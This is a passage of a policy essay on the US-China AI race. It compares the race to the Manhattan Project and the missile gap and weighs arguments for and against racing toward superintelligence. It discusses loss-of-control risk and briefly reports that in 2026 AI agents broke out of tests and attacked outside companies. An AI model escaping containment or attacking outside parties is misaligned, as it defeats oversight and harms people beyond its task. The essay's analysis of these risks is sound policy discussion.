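American claims about China's intentions have probably been exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Nine years later, the public evidence for such a project is still weak. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only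 that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

Americans seem to have made the opposite error about capability, underestimating China even though anyone can test its models. R1 caused alarm because many Americans had thought China was further behind. Both errors fit the prediction about thin evidence, but the claim that Americans overestimate Chinese intentions still depends on outsiders' readings of public documents. Outside analysts can be confident and wrong, as Americans were in 1947 about how much uranium the Soviet Union had.

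#### Late correction

It is too early to judge the second prediction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in the summer of 2025, began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Soon afterwards, China published its AI Plus plan, which set no target for AGI. The order of events fits the prediction, but many officials have not accepted that there is anything to correct. Also, the largest commitments are the companies' data centres, which their owners would defend on commercial grounds whatever China was doing.

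#### New justifications

The third prediction has the most support. Under President Biden, many officials thought AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it a lasting advantage, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Sacks argued that it would be better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The United States had changed its definition of winning and partly reversed its chip policy, but it was still in a race with China.

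Companies have used the argument just as flexibly. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since a new administration is entitled to a new view of AGI. But the argument has been used to support both restricting chip sales and expanding them, so it depends very little on what China is doing.

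#### Secrecy and dissent

The fourth prediction has been the least accurate. Los Alamos forbade Joseph Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. By contrast, critics of the AI race publish papers, and the heads of the companies write essays about the dangers. Opponents of these critics mostly try to discredit them. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

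The conditions for this prediction may not exist yet. The United States has no government crash program for AGI whose staff would need clearances. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that a race to superintelligence would have to proceed quickly and in secret, without public input.

#### One side's effort creating the other's

So far the evidence for the last prediction is mostly about chips. The United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and China now has what looks like a crash program to make its own. China had already wanted a chip industry for years, so the restrictions probably made the effort more urgent without being its only cause. No comparable Chinese program for AGI has appeared.

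There are smaller signs of an effect on AI itself. At a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry in a collection of essays from Cambridge. The Shanghai remark is one person's impression, but it is the kind of evidence to look for, since a Chinese decision to race would probably begin with advocates of caution losing the policy debate.

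### How AI differs from earlier weapons

#### Public models

In 1960 no American could test a Soviet missile, but anyone can now download a Chinese AI model and compare it with an American one. This should make a scare about capability easier to correct than the missile gap was, although a rival may have more capable models that it has not released. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war because both expected to win.

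AI progress is also fairly easy to fake. The AI expert Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country might spend heavily trying to match an ability its rival only pretended to have. Nikita Khrushchev succeeded in this kind of deception with missiles, which are much harder to fake than software.

#### Commercial demand

Uranium-235 had no customers in 1942, so the plants at Oak Ridge would hardly have been built without the fear of Germany. AI companies do have customers, and they compete with each other, so they would keep building even if every American official decided that China was not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this contrast in the headline of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, where he adds that American companies are racing.

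Better intelligence about Germany in the summer of 1942 might have produced a slower and cheaper bomb project, but better intelligence about China would probably slow AI much less. This difference is the biggest weakness in the argument from precedent. Fear of China matters more for government decisions, such as whether to require safety tests or pay for military AI.

#### Private developers

Arms firms have often warned about foreign weapons in ways that would help their own sales, as Herbert Mulliner did about German naval guns and Thomas Lanphier did about Soviet missiles. Unlike those firms, AI companies also employ many of the people a government would need to check their claims. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

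Private ownership also makes AI harder to stop. Kennedy could cancel the nuclear-powered aircraft because the government was the only customer. A president who wanted to slow AI would have to persuade or regulate several companies, each of which could cite its rivals as a reason not to slow down. But AI researchers can quit and join a rival, or criticise their employer in public, more easily than a physicist at Los Alamos could. The advice about using expert influence early may therefore apply better to AI than it did to the bomb.

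#### Easy copying

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A finished AI model is a file, so a spy who steals it has the product itself, though running it at scale still takes many chips. In January 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, published an argument that Chinese companies would probably follow closely if an American company reached superintelligence. Unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States might be no better able to keep a monopoly than it was with the bomb.

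Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for a secret American project. If China can steal the results, the project speeds China up as well. If China cannot, it may feel threatened enough to attack the data centres while it still has time. (They think a limited attack, perhaps by hacking, is more likely than a nuclear one.)

#### A product that may harm its builder

Earlier weapons programs sometimes hurt the countries that ran them, as when anthrax broke out near a Soviet biological facility in 1979. Bombs and germs have no goals of their own, but many researchers worry that a superintelligent system would pursue goals its makers did not intend and that nobody could stop it. Rendall and colleagues count this as a third danger of an AI race, alongside the older dangers of losing the race and starting a war.

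Some critics argue that companies and governments racing to build advanced AI may be pursuing something none of them should want. They compare it to the Trojan horse, since Troy would have been no safer for bringing the horse inside before a neighbouring city did. The competitors are hurrying because they believe that getting advanced AI first would be good for them, but that belief could be mistaken.

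The most important difference is that a country could lose control of the AI it builds, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. When the United States built missiles to close a missile gap that did not exist, it could at least control them. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control over AI is, but in 2026 AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside companies, which makes it hard to treat the risk as purely theoretical.

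### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept nearly all of this history and still think the United States should hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that countries without it would be at the mercy of those that had it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies build such AI first and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post".

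On this view, it matters little that China is not racing today, because its best models are only months behind, its leaders could change their minds in a single meeting, and American analysts missed the Soviet bomb and Iraq's first nuclear program. The argument that justified starting the Manhattan Project would then apply again, because even a small chance that a dictatorship gets a decisive weapon first is worth spending a great deal of money to prevent. A large lead would also let a country slow down near the end and make its system safe.

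Katzke and Futerman reply by accepting the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive and working out its consequences. They argue that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control would be as bad as losing the race. The advantage would be decisive only if progress were too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave the builders very little time to learn to control the system. Any small group that did control it could overpower its own government, so winning the race could endanger the democracy it was meant to protect. A rival that understood this would also have a reason to attack first.

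One analysis concludes that the two countries face a Stag Hunt, or "trust dilemma", rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each would race only if it expected the other to.

The danger of losing control of AI can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 6 to a country, winning alone with a system it controls is worth 10, and losing control is worth 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worse than restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 40 percent. If losing control is instead worth −100, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how likely or how bad a loss of control would be.

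In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the Prisoner's Dilemma, and add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The reply is strong against anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive and easy to control, but weaker on what to do instead. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, because the companies closest to building superintelligence train their most advanced systems in commercial data centres and sell them to the public. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control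 is a poor fit for AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

A country could also try to stay ahead without a crash program. Katzke and Futerman note that keeping a general lead in technology, the main American policy when they wrote, does not require a race to superintelligence. The lead would give the United States time to watch for signs that China had decided to race after all, such as leading researchers no longer publishing or computing power coming under central control. This works only if the United States would notice those signs before China could overtake it. With a lead of about seven months it probably would, though a small, well-hidden project might go unnoticed for longer.
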